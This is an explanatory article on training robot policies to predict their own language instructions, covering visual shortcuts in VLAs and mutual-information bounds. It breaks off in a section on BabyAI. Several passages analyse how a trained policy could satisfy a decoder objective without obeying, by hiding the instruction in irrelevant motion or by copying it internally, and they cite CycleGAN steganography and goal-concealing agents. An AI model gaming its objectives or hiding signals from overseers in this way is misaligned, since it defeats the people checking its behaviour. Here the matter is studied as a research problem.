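# Training robot policies to predict their own instructions

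## What does it mean to train a policy to predict its own instruction?

Instruction prediction is a way of training robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A neural network takes an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", along with images from the robot's cameras, and turns both into movement. Ordinarily the network learns only to produce the right movements. Instruction prediction also requires that a second network, the decoder, be able to recover the instruction from the first network's internal state or from the movements it produces. Navigation researchers were using objectives of this kind by 2018. The idea returned in 2026 in work on robot arms, where several groups have found that networks infer the task from the images and largely ignore the instruction.

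### Policies, demonstrations and instructions

In robotics, a policy is the network that controls the robot. It is trained to map what the robot observes to what the robot does next. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, lists the usual inputs as images from one or more cameras, the instruction, and readings of the robot's joints. The output is often a short sequence of future actions.

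Most such policies learn from demonstrations. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the recording becomes training data. Behaviour cloning is the standard recipe: it adjusts the policy until the policy reproduces the recorded actions. Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2023), in *Improving Long-Horizon Imitation Through Instruction Prediction*, write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

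$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \cdot)$$

Here $a_t$ is the recorded action at step $t$, and $\pi(a_t \mid \cdot)$ is the probability the policy gives that action. The dot stands for the policy's inputs, and the instruction enters the formula only as one of them. Training strengthens the instruction's influence if it makes the recorded action easier to predict, but puts almost no pressure on the policy to use it when the picture is already enough.

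A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on web data to connect pictures with text. *RT-2* (2023) introduced the term. It further trained two existing vision-language models on robot recordings to output robot actions as text tokens. Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, according to Kadam and Parsa. Some companies' models can clean homes that were not in the training data. Most VLAs still learn by behaviour cloning on demonstrations paired with instructions, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026).

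In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), a simulated robot follows a written route description through a building that it sees in images. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu et al., 2017) introduced the standard benchmark, Room-to-Room (R2R). It has 7,189 routes, about ten metres long on average, sampled from photographic scans of 90 buildings. Crowdworkers wrote three descriptions of each route. One description sends the robot upstairs and to the right, then continues: "Go past the bathroom and stop next to the bed." The robot moves between fixed viewpoints, must choose when to stop, and succeeds if it ends within three metres of the goal.

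People succeeded 86.4% of the time in the test buildings. The first neural agent reached 20.4%, against 13.2% for an agent that picked a random direction and kept walking. In validation runs, the neural agent succeeded 38.6% of the time in buildings it had trained on and 21.8% in new ones. Anderson and colleagues took this as a sign that the links it had learned between words and sights were specific to the training buildings. Still, an agent starting in a large house could be sent to many places, while a robot arm's tabletop often leaves only one sensible guess about the task.

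### How far the picture alone will take a robot

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how good that guess is. On three datasets, they trained a VLA with the instruction masked throughout and compared it with the same architecture trained in the usual way.

| Test | Success with instruction | Success without | What the scene gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% | Nearly always the task |
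| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | The task |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | The task |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | The task |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | Nothing: several tasks share one scene |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | Near 0% | Little: the scenes look unlike the training data |

RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen benchmark, and the tasks here have a humanoid robot move bottles, cups and food between containers. The test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, and removing the instruction lowered the average score by about three points (the paper's results tables give 44.7% for the model without instructions, a rounding-sized difference). Differences on individual tasks were much larger and went in both directions. The model without instructions scored 70% on putting a bottle into a cabinet, compared with 46% for the model with them, but only 26% compared with 60% on moving an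 object from a plate to a bowl. These figures are noisy because each task had only fifty trials, but the instructions probably did matter for some tasks.

The LIBERO results are cleaner, because one trained model produced all four masked scores. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene goes with a single task, and the masked model did nearly as well as the normal one, or in one case slightly better. The Goal suite has ten tasks, which *LIBERO* (2023) describes as sharing the same objects in fixed positions and differing only in the goal. There the masked model's score fell to 9.8%. A policy that picked one of the ten tasks at random and executed it perfectly would score 10%, so 9.8% is about what one would expect from a capable policy with no information about which task to do. The contrast shows that the policy needs the instruction when the scene leaves the task ambiguous.

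For the third comparison, the group trained on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of real-robot recordings, and tested in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated versions of real robot set-ups. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) found a strong correlation between scores in SimplerEnv and scores on physical robots. The masked model reached an action loss of 0.13 in training, compared with 0.08 for the normal model, but almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv. Lian and colleagues regard this failure as the key evidence that the model had relied on incidental cues such as lighting or background, which predicted the right actions in the recordings but were useless elsewhere. They call the two losses "comparable", which is generous, since the masked model's loss is over 50% higher. Still, the result shows that a policy can fit its demonstrations reasonably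 well without the words and then fail in a new setting, so a low action loss is poor evidence that a policy uses its instruction.

These experiments show that the data allow a solution that doesn't use the instructions. They don't show that ordinary VLAs ignore language, because the masked model was never given an instruction, and the normal model could not have scored 97.4% on LIBERO Goal without using the words. Finding out whether finished models adopt the language-free solution requires testing those models.

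*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested released VLAs that had trained with instructions, removing the instruction only at test time. OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used open model, scored 83.2%, 98.2% and 85.0% on LIBERO Spatial, Object and Long, and 10.0% on Goal, a pattern close to the masked model's. Another model, $\pi_0$, fell to 28.0%, 26.8% and 15.6% on Spatial, Object and Long, so models vary a lot in how much they depend on the picture. Some of that drop may come from the empty instruction being an unfamiliar input. When given new, feasible instructions in familiar scenes, OpenVLA-OFT's gripper touched the requested object in 4.7% of trials and the object from the old training task in 83.6%. For $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%.

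Researchers call this failure a visual shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) defines it as using visual features that correlate with the task as substitutes for the instruction, and describes a direct test for it. Two tasks are each filmed from a different camera angle during training, and the angles are swapped at test time. A policy that relies on the camera angle will then perform the other task instead of the one requested. Several models failed this test, but the small model SmolVLA showed no shortcut behaviour even with the largest difference in angle, so the dataset alone does not determine whether a policy learns the shortcut.

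The dataset makes it easy for a policy to ignore the instruction. Operators usually repeat one task many times in one fixed scene, so when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is nearly always "open the cabinet". *APT* (2026) includes a short proof that when the scene almost determines the instruction, a policy that receives only the scene can nearly match the training loss of one that also receives the instruction.

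### Adding the instruction to the loss

The most direct fix is to record several tasks in each scene, and Lian and colleagues recommend it as the long-term solution. It is also expensive, and a great deal of existing data has the flaw already. Instruction prediction keeps the data and changes the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{instruction}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{instruction}} = -\sum_j \log g(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1},\, r)$$

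The $x_j$ are the words of the instruction, $g$ is the decoder, and $r$ is the decoder's input. The new term is small when the decoder gives high probability to the words the robot received. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts relative to copying the actions, and $\lambda = 0$ gives plain behaviour cloning. When $r$ comes from inside the policy, training adjusts both the decoder and the layers that produced $r$, so the term can affect what the robot does.

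Hejna and colleagues use nearly this formula. Other groups compare numerical summaries of sentences instead of individual words, or turn the decoder's score into a reward. LangForce uses a log-ratio version meant to favour actions that make the instruction more probable than it is given the scene alone. These differences matter less than the choice of $r$. A decoder may be able to guess the instruction if it reads the scene, or copy it if it reads a state that contains the instruction, and neither requires the robot to behave any differently. It therefore makes sense to sort the methods by what the decoder reads.

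Hejna and colleagues predict instructions from observations in small simulated worlds that require planning. Their policy receives a goal, which describes the final state, but not the step-by-step instructions for getting there. An encoder compresses the observations, and both the policy and a decoder read the result. The decoder has to name the current step, such as opening a door. The policy never receives the decoder's output, so the decoder can be removed after training. This method is meant to improve planning rather than obedience to instructions. It might even harm a robot that guesses its task from the scene instead of using the instruction, since it trains the encoder to make the task readable from the scene. Gerigk and colleagues train in the opposite direction. They attach a classifier that tries to name the task from the visual features, then reverse its training signal as it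 passes back to those features, so that they reveal less about the task.

*Vision-Language Navigation with Self-Supervised Auxiliary Reasoning Tasks* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2019) adds a "trajectory retelling" loss to an R2R agent. At each step, the agent combines what it sees with the relevant words of the instruction and carries the result forward in its internal state. After the route is complete, a decoder reads the sequence of states and has to reproduce the instruction. The loss was meant to help the agent form a better account of its past actions. But the states were built partly from the instruction's words, so they could preserve those words for the decoder even if the agent doesn't use them to steer.

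**A skill code.** *Rethinking Mutual Information for Language Conditioned Skill Discovery on Imitation Learning* (Ju, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts a narrow channel between the instruction and the policy. An encoder reads the instruction and the current state and selects one entry from a small learned codebook. The policy then acts on the state and that entry, but does not see the instruction. A decoder learns to rebuild a numerical summary of the instruction from the distinct codes used over a whole demonstration. Since the policy gets its task information through the code, this design comes closer than the others to building in a place for a goal. The earlier *LISA* (2022) uses a similar codebook without the rebuilding step. It argues that the narrow channel and the need to predict the right actions are enough to make the codes carry the language.

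The instruction can be predicted from the behaviour the policy executes. In *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018) had a navigator walk a route, then passed the route to a critic that had learned from human examples to turn routes into instructions. The probability the critic gave to the original instruction became an extra reward for the navigator. Because this reward depends on the route, the navigator can raise it only by walking differently, not by storing the instruction internally. The weakness of this approach is that the critic may misjudge whether a route fits an instruction.

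### Four tests of a goal variable

A low instruction-prediction loss shows that a decoder can recover the words of the instruction. Training may also leave a goal variable inside the policy, an internal state that represents the instructed task and whose value determines which task the policy carries out. A usable goal variable has to pass four tests.

1. One can read the instruction from it.
2. It holds more about the instruction than the scene reveals.
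3. Changing it changes the task that the policy carries out.
4. It works for new scenes and new wordings.

Researchers usually read a model's hidden states with a probe, a second, small model trained to extract some quantity from them. A probe can find information even if nothing depends on it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the identity of the target object stayed readable inside a VLA even while the arm reached for a different object. A probe can also succeed because the image alone identifies the task. This is the case on LIBERO Object, where a probe could name the instruction perfectly from a state that contains only the image. The probe's accuracy therefore has to be compared with that of a predictor that sees only the scene, preferably where one scene serves several tasks.

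Testing whether the state affects the robot's actions requires intervening on it. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment on $\pi_{0.5}$ in which other researchers replaced some of the model's internal image features with those from a run under a different instruction, and the arm could then go to the other target. In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues cut connections in the model. Information about the instruction can reach the action in $\pi_{0.5}$ either directly from the words or through the image features, which pick up the object's name and help to locate it. They moved the requested object away from its place in the training data and ran 200 trials. The intact model reached the object 29 times. It never reached the object with the image path cut, but did so 64 times with the direct path cut. So the model did use its knowledge of where the object was, but the direct influence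 of the words often overrode it.

That result is also the best argument for testing in new scenes. When Zhang and colleagues kept a familiar scene and asked for a different object, $\pi_0$ moved the arm to where that object had stood during training, even though it was no longer there. An experimenter who checked only whether new words produce new movements would have concluded that the policy followed the instruction. Paraphrased instructions need a separate test, since Gerigk and colleagues point to evidence that VLAs may fail on them despite being pretrained on language.

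A decoder on a hidden state or a skill code trains the policy for readability, and the other three properties may or may not follow. The route-based reward of Wang and colleagues instead trains the navigator's behavior, without directly training how it represents its task. Even a large gain in success would therefore not show whether the navigator has an internal goal variable.

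## What can an instruction-prediction loss force a policy to learn?

Suppose a robot arm faces a table with a mug and a bowl. The instruction was "take the mug" in 95% of the demonstrations and "take the bowl" in the other 5%, and the demonstrator always took the object named. One policy learns to take the named object, while another learns to take the mug every time. An instruction-prediction loss ought to favour the first policy, and the example is small enough that we can calculate by how much, and find which policies score just as well without following the instructions.

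### Obedience measured in bits

Write $s$ for the scene, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action, which here is simply the object the arm takes. Before the arm moves, an observer who knows the dataset can already guess the instruction fairly well. The entropy of the instruction given the scene measures the uncertainty that remains:

$$H(\ell \mid s) = -\sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid s)\log_2 p(\ell \mid s) = 0.95 \times 0.074 + 0.05 \times 4.32 \approx 0.286 \text{ bits}$$

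Each term multiplies the probability of an instruction by its surprise, $-\log_2 p$. If half the demonstrations had used the bowl instruction, the entropy would be 1 bit, as for a fair coin.

Now the observer watches the arm and guesses again. The uncertainty left at that point is $H(\ell \mid a, s)$. Conditional mutual information is the average log ratio between the instruction's probability with and without knowledge of the action. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio turns it into a difference of two entropies:

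$$I(\ell; a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(\ell \mid a, s)}{p(\ell \mid s)}\right] = H(\ell \mid s) - H(\ell \mid a, s)$$

The table shows scores for three policies. The "best decoder loss" is $H(\ell \mid a,s)$, the lowest average loss that any decoder could reach given the scene and the action.

| Policy | Information, 95:5 scene | Best decoder loss, 95:5 scene | Information, balanced scene | Best decoder loss, balanced scene |
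|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the object named | 0.286 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always takes the mug | 0 | 0.286 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the object not named | 0.286 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The contrary policy in the last row scores as well as the obedient one, because an observer who has watched it for a while can infer the instruction perfectly by inverting its behaviour. Mutual information depends on whether different instructions lead to different actions, not on which action goes with which instruction. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that any invertible transformation of the variables leaves mutual information unchanged. The link between the word "mug" and actual mugs therefore has to come from either the action loss or a decoder that learned what people mean.

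The 0.286 bits are also unevenly spread. The pointwise mutual information is 4.32 bits when the obedient arm takes the bowl on request and 0.074 bits when it takes the mug, so the 5% of demonstrations that feature the bowl account for about three quarters of the total.

Conditioning on the scene $s$ also matters. Suppose the dataset has a second scene with only a drawer in it, where the instruction is always "open the drawer". A policy could ignore the instruction, opening drawers when it sees them and otherwise taking mugs. The instruction would still be easy to predict from the action alone, since the scene determines both, so the unconditional information $I(\ell;a)$ would be high. Conditioning on $s$ removes the information that the instruction and action share only because of the scene.

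Entropy cannot be negative, so the identity implies a ceiling:

$$I(\ell; a \mid s) \le H(\ell \mid s)$$

An action can't provide more information about the instruction than the scene leaves uncertain. On LIBERO Object, where each scene goes with one task, that limit is zero bits, so on that suite's data alone no policy can score above one that ignores the instruction. On LIBERO Goal, where ten equally common tasks share a scene, the limit is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Lian and colleagues call the low-limit condition "information collapse" and conclude that ordinary imitation can't overcome it, so the loss should reward information explicitly. But the same limit applies to that reward. On the same data, an added information term can give the 0.286 bits more weight in the loss, but it can't add to them.

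### A decoder's loss as a bound on information

For a real robot nobody can compute $p(\ell \mid a, s)$ exactly, because it depends on everything the policy might do under every instruction. The standard workaround dates from 2003, when Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, showed that any decoder at all provides a lower bound on mutual information. Let $q(\ell \mid a, s)$ be the decoder's probability for the instruction. The true posterior predicts the instruction at least as well on average as $q$ does, and the shortfall is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative:

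$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(\ell \mid a,s)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(\ell \mid a,s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right] \ge 0$$

Substituting this into the identity gives

$$I(\ell;a\mid s) \;\ge\; H(\ell\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(\ell\mid a,s)\right] = H(\ell\mid s) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{instruction}}$$

The two sides are equal when the decoder matches the true posterior. The original bound did not condition on a scene. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses the conditional form, but its decoder recovers actions rather than instructions, given the current state and the states those actions lead to.

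Since $H(\ell \mid s)$ doesn't depend on the policy, lowering the instruction-prediction loss raises the minimum information that the actions must carry about the instruction. The best argument for the approach is that a decoder reading the policy's actions can reach a loss below $H(\ell \mid s)$ only if those actions depend on the instruction, however powerful the decoder is.

The argument requires knowing $H(\ell \mid s)$, though, so a drop in the loss is not enough to apply it. For example, if the policy that always grabs the mug is given a new decoder that assigns each instruction a probability of one half, the loss starts at 1 bit. As the decoder learns that "take the mug" is much more common, the loss falls by 0.714 bits to 0.286, with no change in the robot's behavior.

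Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, note that the entropy term is often unknown. The bound can then still rank two variables by how much they reveal, but it can't give a total. Training another decoder that sees only the scene gives an estimate of $H(\ell \mid s)$. But a decoder's loss can only overestimate the entropy, so subtracting one decoder's loss from the other's no longer gives a guaranteed minimum. If the scene-only decoder still predicted a probability of one half, the subtraction would give 0.714 bits of information for the mug-only policy, when the true figure is zero. The scene-only decoder therefore needs to be as well trained as the one it is compared with, ideally with the same architecture and data.

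### How little a policy loses by ignoring the words

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also write it as the extent to which the instruction helps to predict the action:

$$I(\ell;a\mid s) = H(a\mid s) - H(a\mid s,\ell)$$

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, the paper that introduced the robot policy BayesVLA, use this to show how cheap it is to ignore language. $H(a\mid s,\ell)$ is the lowest behaviour-cloning loss that any policy could reach with both inputs. Call it $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}}$. $H(a \mid s)$ is the lowest loss for a policy that receives only the scene, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}}$. Now assume that the scene nearly determines the instruction, so that $H(\ell\mid s)\le\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. The ceiling then gives

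$$0 \;\le\; H(a\mid s) - H(a\mid s,\ell) \;\le\; H(\ell\mid s) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

and therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} + \varepsilon$$

*APT*, from an overlapping group, repeats the same steps. At the table with the mug and the bowl, the bound is exact. The obedient policy predicts every demonstration with certainty and has a loss of zero. The best policy without the instruction gives the mug 95% and the bowl 5%, and its loss is 0.286 bits. (A policy that gave the bowl no chance at all would have an infinite loss, so the best scene-only policy hedges in its probabilities. A robot that carries out the most probable action will still take the mug every time.)

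The difference is smaller when averaged over a whole demonstration. Once the arm is visibly moving toward the mug, the image reveals the instruction, and the words add no information for the rest of the movement. If every frame shows where the arm has already gone, the 0.286 bits are the total for the entire demonstration, or about 0.0014 bits per step over 200 steps. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that the instruction is nearly certain for most individual frames.

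The proof is correct, but it establishes only that a vision-only policy with nearly the best loss exists. Xu and colleagues say that this shortcut causes the trained model to become a vision-only policy. That doesn't follow, because the policy that follows instructions still has a lower loss, and a sufficiently thorough optimiser would find it. *APT* adds the argument that the vision-only policy is simpler to learn, so training is biased towards it when the action expert (the part of a VLA that produces continuous movements) starts from random values. This seems plausible, but it is a hypothesis about optimisation and doesn't follow from the inequality.

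BayesVLA trains a scene-only policy first and adds language afterward, so its second stage relies on the same small gap to teach the policy its instructions. If $\varepsilon$ were too small to learn from, that stage would fail too. Whether a policy learns its instructions therefore probably depends on how early and how easily the network finds the gap, and the inequality doesn't describe either. The bound also concerns log-probabilities, while many VLAs train on a squared error between predicted and recorded movements, so one can't read $\varepsilon$ directly off their loss curves.

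Adding an instruction-prediction term with weight $\lambda$ can strengthen the incentive to obey. In the example, obedience lowers the action loss by 0.286 bits and can lower the instruction loss by up to another 0.286 bits, for a total weighted advantage of up to $0.286\,(1+\lambda)$. The added incentive is large if $\lambda$ is large, but it disappears if the policy can lower the instruction loss by the same amount without obeying.

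### Low loss without obedience

The easiest way to lower an instruction-prediction loss is to guess the instruction from the scene. A decoder that sees only the table names the right instruction 95% of the time, at a loss of 0.286 bits. If most scenes in a dataset go with a single task, the average loss will be close to zero even if the policy contributes nothing. Hiding the scene from the decoder doesn't help much, because the policy's hidden state usually contains it. LangForce has the decoder read states that the model computes from the picture alone, so guessing from the scene can lower its loss too. Comparing that loss with the loss of a well-trained scene-only decoder would show whether this is happening.

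A policy can also copy the instruction. Suppose the decoder reads a hidden state $h$ that the network computes from both the scene and the instruction. One of the numbers in $h$ could be 1 for "bowl" and 0 for "mug", and the layers that choose the action could give that number a weight of zero. The decoder's loss would be zero, in the balanced scene as much as in the lopsided one, while the arm went on taking the mug. Since the network computes the action from $h$, the data-processing inequality applies:

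$$I(\ell;a\mid s) \;\le\; I(\ell;h\mid s)$$

An action can't carry more information about the instruction than the hidden state does, but it can carry much less. The instruction-prediction loss increases the information in the hidden state, but the information in the action can still stay at zero. Route retelling in navigation has this problem.

Keeping the instruction readable in $h$ may still help. If training on robot data damages a VLA's understanding of language, as *APT* argues, then a term that preserves the instruction removes one obstacle to using it, but doesn't train the policy to use it. Moving the decoder to a layer that the instruction hasn't reached prevents copying, but then the decoder again has to guess the instruction from the scene.

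The third possibility remains even when the decoder reads only what the robot does. For example, the arm could always take the mug but tilt its wrist by two degrees when the instruction is "take the bowl". A decoder trained alongside the policy would learn what the tilt means, and its loss would go to zero. The bound is correct here, because if $a$ includes the wrist angle, the action does carry 0.286 bits about the instruction. A better estimator of mutual information would give the same value. The objective itself does not distinguish a movement that carries out the task from one that only signals which task was given.

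### Have networks learned to signal in this way?

Image-translation networks can learn to satisfy a reconstruction loss by hiding information in their outputs. CycleGAN trains one network, $F$, to turn images of one kind into another, and a second network, $G$, to turn them back. A "cycle consistency" loss penalizes differences between $G(F(x))$ and the original image $x$. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. The photographs it reconstructed from its own maps were nearly perfect, even though a map omits most of what a photograph shows. In one case, black dots on a white roof were reproduced exactly, though that area looked plain grey in the map.

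$F$ had encoded the photograph in faint, fine-grained variations in the map's colours. Chu and colleagues found that adding invisible noise, of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth, large-scale changes to the map had little effect, which suggests that $G$ relied mostly on the hidden signal rather than the visible map.

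The photograph corresponds to the instruction, the map to the behaviour and $G$ to the decoder. A robot would need to hide far less information than CycleGAN did, since choosing among ten tasks takes only 3.3 bits. A robot policy can also reach a low loss by obeying the instruction, whereas CycleGAN had to hide information because maps don't contain the dots on roofs. In the mug-and-bowl example, if the total loss also rewards copying an obedient demonstrator, obeying gives a lower total loss than signalling because it lowers both terms. Signalling is a danger mainly when it is easier to learn than obeying, or when the decoder's score is the only training signal.

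There seems to be no published case of an instruction-following robot that learned to hide its instruction in irrelevant movement. The nearest evidence comes from skill discovery, where a simulated robot receives a random code instead of an instruction and trains so that a decoder can recover the code from the states it visits. Park and colleagues found that on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, two standard methods, DIAYN and DADS, learned to strike different poses on the spot rather than walk in different ways, and the decoder could recover the code from the joint angles. On both Ant and HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, the trained policies ended up closer to their starting state than a policy that acted at random.

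More training can make this worse. In a task where HalfCheetah had to jump hurdles, controllers built on the skills from DIAYN and DADS did worse after 2 million episodes of skill discovery than after 500,000. Park and colleagues attribute the decline to a preference for predictable, and therefore static, behaviour. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) gives a similar diagnosis, that any mapping between codes and states satisfies the objective, however small the region of states it covers. A random code has no correct behaviour, so these robots weren't disobeying instructions, but they do show that a recoverability objective tends to produce small movements when those are enough to satisfy it.

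An agent that also receives a task reward can learn to signal its goal while still reaching it. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) trained an agent in a five-by-five grid with a goal in the top left or top right corner. The agent received a reward for reaching the correct corner and a small bonus for $I(\text{action};\text{goal}\mid\text{state})$. It revealed the goal by moving towards the correct side on its first step, and it still reached the goal. It could do both because several routes were equally short and some revealed more about the goal than others. The objective still allowed arbitrary conventions, however. The agent could sometimes go up instead of sideways, provided it did so for only one of the two goals.

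In a second game, the same group reversed the sign of the bonus, so the agent was rewarded for concealing its goal. In about half of the training runs, it learned to take a longer route to pick up a master key that fitted both doors, giving up some reward to do so. An information term with a high enough weight can therefore make an agent perform worse on its task, although this experiment rewarded hiding the goal rather than revealing it.

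Robot motion can carry such signals. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) marks a policy so that someone with a secret key can identify it from the robot's motion. The mark must leave the distribution of actions in each situation unchanged. *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel* (2026) extends the idea to whole messages, which the robot sends while a fixed policy carries out its main task. Engineers deliberately designed both schemes and chose the keys, so these papers aren't evidence that training will produce such signals unprompted.

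One precaution is to show the decoder only the relevant variables, such as which object moved and where it ended up. Park and colleagues did this in their manipulation experiments, where all the methods considered only the target object. However, somebody has to specify those variables by hand. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes an earlier method, DUSDi, that rewards information in the target variables and penalises it in the others, so it would directly penalise information carried by the tilt of a wrist.

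Another precaution is to train the decoder on human demonstrations and then freeze it, so that it can't learn a private code. This handles the contrary policy, because the decoder would interpret a bowl in the gripper as "take the bowl". Freezing is less effective against small signals. Chu and colleagues held $G$ fixed and used gradient descent to alter a map until $G$ produced a photograph of their choice. This worked for virtually any starting map, with changes too small to see. Training with $F$ had made their $G$ unusually easy to manipulate, so a decoder trained only on human demonstrations might be harder to manipulate, but freezing alone doesn't rule out such signals.

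### Where the gradient goes

All of this assumes that the loss can affect the policy in the first place. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the decoder's. A robot dataset supplies the demonstrator's recorded action $a^*$, and it is tempting to train the decoder on that:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{instruction}} = -\log q_\phi(\ell \mid a^*, s), \qquad \nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{instruction}} = 0$$

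The policy's parameters don't appear in this loss, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. Adding this loss to the action loss, with any weight $\lambda$, produces the same policy as leaving it out. The decoder may become very good at distinguishing taking a mug from taking a bowl, but it learns about the demonstrator, not the policy. Barber and Agakov maximise their bound by alternately improving the encoder and the decoder, holding the other fixed each time. Here the encoder, which turns instructions into actions, is a person whose movements have already been recorded, so only the decoder can be improved.

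If the policy and the decoder share an image encoder, the loss's gradient changes the features the policy receives but not the layers that choose the action. Even the encoder may not change much if the decoder also receives $a^*$, because the decoder can infer from $a^*$ which object the demonstrator took and needs little from the image. If the decoder doesn't receive $a^*$, the gradient trains the shared features to make the instruction easier to predict from the scene. That can help with planning, as Hejna and colleagues intended, but it doesn't train the policy to use its instruction. If the shared layers come after the instruction has entered the network, the network can easily reduce the loss by copying the instruction through to the decoder.

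The loss bears on obedience directly only when the decoder scores actions that the policy itself produces. If the policy outputs a continuous movement, the gradient can pass through the decoder into the movement and from there into the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{instruction}} = -\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_a \log q_\phi(\ell \mid a, s), \qquad a = \pi_\theta(s,\ell)$$

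If the policy chooses among discrete actions, or the robot has to complete a route before anyone can judge it, the decoder's log-probability can serve as a reward, as in the navigation work of Wang and colleagues. Training then makes an action more likely when a high score follows it. In practice, this can't reinforce an action the policy never tries. In the mug-and-bowl example, a policy that never takes the bowl can't be rewarded for taking it until some randomness sends the arm there.

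Strouse and colleagues compute the gradient of the information directly, without a decoder, by comparing the policy under each goal with its average over all goals. The gradient has two parts. The first makes the current action more revealing of the goal, and the second steers the agent towards states in which later actions can be revealing. A policy trained only on recorded scenes receives just the first part, because the next image in a recording doesn't depend on the policy's actions.

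Scoring the policy's own actions also means the trainer no longer has to use the instructions in the proportions in which people recorded them. At the same table, with the same mug and bowl, the trainer can ask for the bowl half the time and use the decoder to score what the arm does. This raises the ceiling from 0.286 bits to 1 bit without any new demonstrations. However, the decoder's only training data on taking the bowl is still the original 5% of demonstrations.

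## Does predicting instructions from observations make a policy act better?

A decoder can't copy its target words if it reads only the policy's visual features, or if it has to predict words that the policy doesn't receive, such as the next step of a plan. In both cases, any gain in success has to come from better features, because the loss doesn't directly reward following instructions.

### Naming what the agent sees

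Hermann, Hill and colleagues used the first of these designs in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017). They placed an agent in a simulated room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction. The 59 possible words described shape, colour, pattern, relative size or relative shade. The agent learned by reinforcement learning rather than from demonstrations, with a reward of 1 for walking to the right object and −1 for walking to the wrong one.

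At every step, a word-prediction network was also trained to predict the instruction from the current image. It used the agent's image layers, and its output layer shared weights with the word vectors the agent used to read instructions. A view of a ladder therefore had to produce features that matched the vector for "ladder". This probably helps an agent that has to connect words with objects.

The agent learned nothing from rewards alone in millions of episodes. The agent that learned fastest combined word prediction with three other auxiliary tasks: predicting the next image, predicting rewards, and getting extra practice at estimating future reward. Hermann and colleagues don't quantify what word prediction contributed by itself.

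In this experiment, the agent had to use the word to earn rewards. Objects and words varied at random, so an agent that ignored the word would have earned about zero on average. Word prediction only had to help it learn what the words meant. A robot arm trained to copy demonstrations of one task per scene can ignore the instruction, because the scene alone identifies the task. Lian and colleagues warn that training a VLA to predict its instruction from the scene can strengthen this visual shortcut.

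### Predicting the steps of a plan

Hejna and colleagues used the second design, with a policy that receives only the goal and a decoder that names the steps. They tested it mainly in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and has to do tasks such as moving objects and opening locked doors. A scripted expert supplied the demonstrations and described each step as it went, for example "open the grey door".

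Training minimises the usual weighted sum of action loss and instruction loss, with $\lambda = 0.7$ in BabyAI. The decoder $g_\psi$ reads the encoder's hidden states $z_1, z_2, \dots$, one for each time step, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{instruction}} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log g_\psi\!\left(x^{(i)}_j \mid x^{(i)}_1,\dots,x^{(i)}_{j-1},\, z_1,\dots,z_{T_i-1}\right)$$

Here $x^{(i)}_j$ is the $j$-th word of step $i$, and $T_i$ is the time when that step begins. A single layer turns hidden states into actions, so nearly all of the policy's computation happens in the encoder, which both losses train.

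A mask limits the decoder to hidden states up to a cut-off. The formula puts the cut-off just before the step begins, while the paper's text also allows observations made during the step. Without the mask, the decoder could work out that a step was to open a door from hidden states recorded after the door was open. The mask means that the hidden states have to contain enough information to work out what should happen next. Removing it lowered the success rate on BossLevel, BabyAI's hardest level, from 70.3% to 50.1%, although the unmasked runs varied a lot.

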